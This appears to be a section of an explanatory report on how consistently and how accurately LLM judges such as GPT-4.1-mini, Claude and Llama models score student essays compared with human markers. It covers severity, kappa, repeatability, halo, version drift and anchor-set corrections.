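A comparison with two teachers would show how closely GPT-4.1-mini's ratings match theirs. It wouldn't show whether GPT-4.1-mini gives an essay the same rating twice, or whether its ratings match those of another model or its own next version. Each of these questions needs its own test, because a model can do well on one and badly on the others.

### How well models agree on Q

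Inoshita and colleagues repeated their procedure with two other models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The table shows how strongly the scores from each pair of models correlated.

| Score | GPT and Gemini | GPT and Claude | Gemini and Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.483 | 0.114 | 0.148 | 0.249 |
| Evidence rarity | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.563 | 0.616 |
| Final score | 0.505 | 0.489 | 0.402 | 0.465 |

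The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that two sets of scores have in common. For Q, that share is about 23% for GPT and Gemini but only about 1% for GPT and Claude, so an essay's Q depends heavily on which model rates it. The scores for evidence rarity agree better, partly because they share a step that Q lacks. The models only had to pick out the evidence, and the same formula then measured how unusual it was.

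Low agreement is less surprising when a rating requires interpretation. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, LLM judges easily agreed on the mechanical parts of the marking scheme but disagreed on the interpretive parts.

The paper doesn't report how many essays the three models rated, or whether any were written by AI. If some were, agreement about the students' essays could be even weaker, because two models that both rated the AI essays as more logical would show a positive correlation even if their ratings of the students' essays were unrelated.

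Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, gave nearly every essay the same Q. This makes its low correlations hard to interpret.

### Agreement, correlation and weighted kappa

Suppose three judges rate the validity of 20 essays. These ratings are invented.

| Number of essays | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
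| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Judges A and B give the same rating to 16 of the 20 essays, but their ratings have a correlation of only 0.22. Each judge gives 0.5 to 17 essays, so about 15 ratings would match even if one judge's ratings were randomly shuffled. The correlation is low because the judges agree on only one of the five essays that either of them rated 1.0.

Statisticians call this problem restricted range. When scores hardly vary, a few essays determine the correlation, and it can be low even if the judges rarely disagree. If Claude 3 Haiku had given every essay the same Q, the correlation would have been undefined.

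Judge C always rates an essay one level below Judge A. Correlation ignores this difference, but weighted kappa takes account of it:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the ratings) / (average squared difference after shuffling)

Each level counts as one point. Judges A and B differ by one level on four of the 20 essays, so their average squared difference is 4/20 = 0.20. Shuffling the ratings would raise it to 0.255 on average, so kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.255 = 0.22. Judges A and C differ by one level on every essay, so their average squared difference is 1. Shuffling would raise it to 1.255 on average, so kappa is 1 − 1/1.255 = 0.20.

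| Pair | Same rating | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A and C | 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Judges B and C have almost the same kappa with Judge A, but they disagree with A in different ways. Adding one level to all of Judge C's ratings would make them match Judge A's, while no simple correction would do the same for Judge B's. It therefore helps to report each judge's average rating as well. For Q, Inoshita and colleagues report only correlations between the models, which don't show whether one model was stricter than another.

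### Strict and lenient judges

A judge's severity is how low or high it scores overall compared with other judges of the same essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the severity of 12 models from four providers on 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were by American school students. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

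On the Brazilian essays, which are scored out of 1,000 points, the most lenient and the strictest judge were 219 points apart on average. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
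| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

All 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, yet Sonnet's scores were 149 points lower on average.

The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites where students submit practice essays, with no details of the markers. These scores are an uncertain standard, but the 219-point spread doesn't depend on them. Two trained readers had marked each American essay. Their averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the strictest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% apart, depending on the essay set. The extremes of 11 judges will be further apart than two readers, but after allowing for this, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as between the readers.

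A newer model shows a similar pattern. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exam questions, Claude Opus 5 graded 21 essays that three smaller models had already graded. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with that of gpt-oss-120b, one of the three, but the two models' weighted kappa was only 0.64. The essays came from three tiers of ability, which makes it easier to agree on a ranking. Without human grades, it is unclear which model's standard was better.

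How severely a model marks also changes with the task. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had several models mark trial exams from Estonia on a 27-point scale. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.71 points above the human markers for 9th-grade essays and 4.68 points above them for 12th-grade essays. Telling it to be less lenient with the older students reduced the 12th-grade gap only to 4.27 points.

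The students' average Q therefore depends on how strictly GPT-4.1-mini rates as well as on the logic of their essays. A teacher could use it to compare essays that the same model rated with the same prompt, but not to decide whether the students met a fixed standard.

### Repeating a rating

Most of the judges in Sunkavalli's study gave fairly steady scores. Each scored every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. Sunkavalli measured how reproducible the scores were with a figure called dependability. For the average of k scores from one judge,

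dependability = essay variance / (essay variance + repeat variance / k)

Essay variance comes from differences between essays, and repeat variance comes from differences between the scores the same judge gives the same essay. Overall, the study found an essay variance of 13,716 and a repeat variance of 1,877, which give a dependability of 0.88 for one score and 0.96 for the average of three. Nine of the 12 judges reached at least 0.80 with a single score, and the other three reached it with the average of two.

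The formula has no term for severity, so dependability can approach 1 while every score is 189 points too low. Averaging more scores from the same judge reduces random error but doesn't close that gap. Repeats accounted for only 7.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% for the judges' overall severity and 14.3% for their disagreements about particular essays.

Steady scores were not especially accurate. On the American essays, Sunkavalli compared each judge's typical error with the typical difference between the two trained readers. Even the best judge's error was larger than that difference on three of the four sets of essays. On one set, its error was 3.54 points, while the readers differed by 1.88.

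In *Can AI grade your essays?*, Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2025) found less consistent judges. They had five models each mark 20 stories by German pupils ten times, and measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when repeated scores for the same story vary much less than scores for different stories. It was 0.84 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for OpenAI's o1-preview, but close to zero for Llama 3 70B and Mixtral. The later Llama 3.3 70B was one of the judges that needed only one score in Sunkavalli's study, so the result for Llama 3 may not apply to newer open models.

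A consistent judge can also look inconsistent when its marks fall in a narrow range. In Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, five models each marked 67 Italian university essays three times. The measure of consistency was Kendall's W, which is 1 when every run ranks the essays in the same order. For coherence, W was only 0.09 to 0.31. For pertinence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave every essay the maximum of 6 in all three runs, yet its W was 0.00 because the essays were all tied and there was no order to reproduce. The low figures for coherence may partly have the same cause, because the models gave most essays marks near the top of the scale.

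### How closely people agree with each other

Disagreement between human markers limits how closely a model judge can be expected to agree with them. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite research on British psychology degrees in which correlations between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. In Estonia's final school exam, two people mark each essay independently, and a third marks it if their scores differ by more than 30%. According to Karjus and colleagues, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed that year, 60% got a higher mark.

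Disagreement between people limits how closely even a perfect judge can match their ratings. Suppose two equally reliable markers give scores that correlate at 0.64, and their errors are independent. A judge that always found an essay's true quality would then correlate at √0.64 = 0.80 with either marker. A judge that correlates at 0.60 has therefore reached three quarters of the maximum.

For logic, the human benchmark can be low, as it was for the experts who rated sufficiency for Wachsmuth and colleagues.

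### How closely judges agree with people

Agreement varied widely across the studies that Li and colleagues gathered, and many results fell below a weighted kappa of 0.70, the level that researchers at ETS prefer for automated scoring. Even within one study, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and collection of essays. Agreement tended to be higher on standard public collections than on small sets of classroom writing, which are closer to what a teacher marks.

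Corsi and colleagues had three more recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark 761 real psychology assignments, including coursework and exams, from three British universities. The best kappa for agreement with human marks was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. A narrower range of marks doesn't explain the differences, because human marks varied most at Manchester Metropolitan, where agreement was lowest. No model was best everywhere. GPT-5.4 came closest to the human marks at Cambridge but was the weakest at ranking assignments from Manchester Metropolitan.

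In the Estonian study, the models' total scores fell within the range of the two human markers for 46% to 68% of 9th-grade essays and 36% to 55% of 12th-grade essays. This range is generous because its lower end is the sum of the lower human mark on each criterion, and its upper end is the sum of the higher marks. It can therefore be much wider than the gap between the two markers' totals.

These results are for overall marks. Three studies also scored content or structure separately from language, and their results conflict.

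The Italian essays were proposals for projects to improve people's wellbeing. Coherence was one of four criteria and covered logical structure and gaps. The models' coherence marks barely correlated with the human ones (−0.12 to 0.01). The models also gave higher marks than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 9.90 out of 10 for coherence, while people averaged 8.31. Weighted kappa for the total marks was close to zero for all five models.

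The human marks in that study were bunched too, with half of the totals between 25 and 28 out of 30, so even a good judge would have had trouble reproducing their order. Gaggioli and colleagues also had no record of which marker gave which score, so they couldn't calculate how well the two markers agreed. The study shows that these models failed to reproduce the marks, but it doesn't show how much of that failure was due to the models rather than the marks.

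In the German study, 37 teachers marked the stories, and most stories received five or six marks each. The table shows how the models' average marks correlated with the teachers'.

| Criterion | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Expression and sentence structure | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Plot logic | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Main part | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Introduction | 0.33 | 0.13 |

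Plot logic, meaning that the story has no logical breaks, is the criterion closest to coherence in Q. The models agreed with teachers less on plot logic than on spelling, and they scored it more leniently. Teachers gave it an average of 3.93 out of 6, GPT-4o gave 4.81 and o1-preview gave 5.19. Agreement wasn't always lower on content than on language. For headlines and conclusions, o1-preview's ratings correlated with teachers' at about 0.70. With only 20 stories, a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8.

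Kucia and colleagues found the opposite pattern in one collection of essays by learners of English. With a short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B reached a kappa of 0.57 for cohesion but only 0.20 for grammar. In a second collection, kappa was slightly higher for language (0.46) than for content (0.39).

This conflict may arise partly because the studies used different statistics. In the first collection, Llama marked grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale, which lowers kappa even if the model is good at telling which essays have better grammar. The German study used correlations, which consistently harsh marking does not lower.

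None of these studies tested Q itself. The closest result is probably still from Peczuh and colleagues, whose trained model fell well short of human agreement on fallacies.

### Halo between separate scores

A halo effect between separate marks is hard to measure because good writers tend to do well on everything. Sunkavalli first removed the part of each mark predicted by the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then measured halo by how strongly the remainders correlated across criteria.

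Six cheaper models had a median halo of 0.31 when they gave all five marks for a Brazilian essay in one call, and 0.16 when they gave each mark in a separate call. Halo fell for five of the six models. Sunkavalli added this test after the preregistered ones and used only 125 essays, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Seßler and colleagues suggest that a single call would increase halo because a model writes its marks one after another, and each new mark can depend on the earlier ones. In their study, each of GPT-3.5's marks had a correlation of at least 0.86 with its overall mark, while the teachers' correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.90. The results support the decision by Inoshita and colleagues to rate coherence and validity in separate calls.

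It is still unclear whether LLM judges show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned test compared the judges' marks for Brazilian essays with trained readers' marks for American ones. The judges averaged 0.26 and the readers 0.15, which suggested more halo in the judges. But the two groups had marked different essays on different criteria, so Sunkavalli then had the judges mark the American essays on the readers' criteria.

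| Essays | Judges (median) | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| American set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| American set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

This reversed the result. The readers' marks hadn't changed, but their halo had averaged only 0.15 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the judges, so the measure evidently depends on which raters are included. Sunkavalli also ran the second test only after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the comparison with a plan fixed in advance.

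### When the model changes

Companies regularly replace their models with new versions. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
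| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They also had no consistent direction, since Sonnet's ratings rose after one update and fell sharply after the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its average would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well.

When models were updated, their agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the weighted kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Sunkavalli had wrongly predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement, which would have made the changes easy to miss. Sunkavalli used all the models through Amazon's cloud service, so some of the changes could come from the software that runs the models.

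### Checks before relying on a judge

The most useful check is an anchor set, a group of essays that both people and the judge have scored. For Q, two teachers could independently rate the coherence and validity of some essays from their own classes. If their average Q were 0.70 and the judge's 0.55, they could add 0.15 to the judge's scores.

In Sunkavalli's study, adding the same number to every score reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 essays. The remaining error came largely from disagreements about particular essays, which this correction can't fix.

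The correction matters most when a score decides whether someone passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. After a correction with 100 anchor essays, the model wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, so a person should decide who passes.

The anchor set for logic may need to be larger than one for grammar. Kucia and colleagues calculated how many essays it took to detect that a model was too strict or too lenient. For Llama 3.1 70B, five or ten were enough for grammar, but content required about 100 with a short prompt and more with a long one. As a rough guide for Q, if the gap between the judge and the teachers has a standard deviation of 0.2 across essays, the average gap would have a margin of error of about 0.07 with 30 essays and 0.04 with 100.

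The anchor essays should range from weak to strong, because a judge's severity can depend on the quality of the essay. Sunkavalli's judges became stricter as the essays got better on two of the four American sets, and more lenient on another. Severity also rose with quality on the assignments that Corsi and colleagues studied, where marks were too high for the weakest work and too low for the strongest. If a judge errs in both directions like this, adding the same amount to every score will make some of the scores less accurate.

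The judge must also rate the anchor essays with the same prompt as the other essays. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall mark instead of five separate ones, one judge's severity changed by 0.79 standard deviations.

A teacher should also pin the model version by choosing a specific dated version instead of a name that always points to the latest one. A provider can still withdraw a pinned version, and Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. A downloaded open model avoids this problem. With a hosted model, the teacher can have the old and new versions score the same anchor essays before switching. Scoring twenty essays would have been enough to detect four of the five changes in the table at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change needed about 100.

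Using more than one judge helps to a lesser extent. Corsi and colleagues found that a weighted average of three models' marks was about as accurate as the best single model at each university. Averaging could spare a teacher from finding out which model is best, but it didn't improve on that model because all three tended to make the same errors. Averaging three judges' marks reduces the typical error by about 42% if their errors are independent and equal in size, but doesn't reduce it at all if their errors are identical.

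Disagreement between judges can also show which essays need a teacher's attention. If three judges rate an essay's coherence 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the average of 0.67 doesn't show that one of them reported a serious contradiction. The teacher can check whether the contradiction is there. The ratings should first be adjusted for each judge's severity, because otherwise a strict judge will disagree with the others about nearly every essay. Because judges can make the same errors, the teacher should also read a few of the essays on which they all agree.
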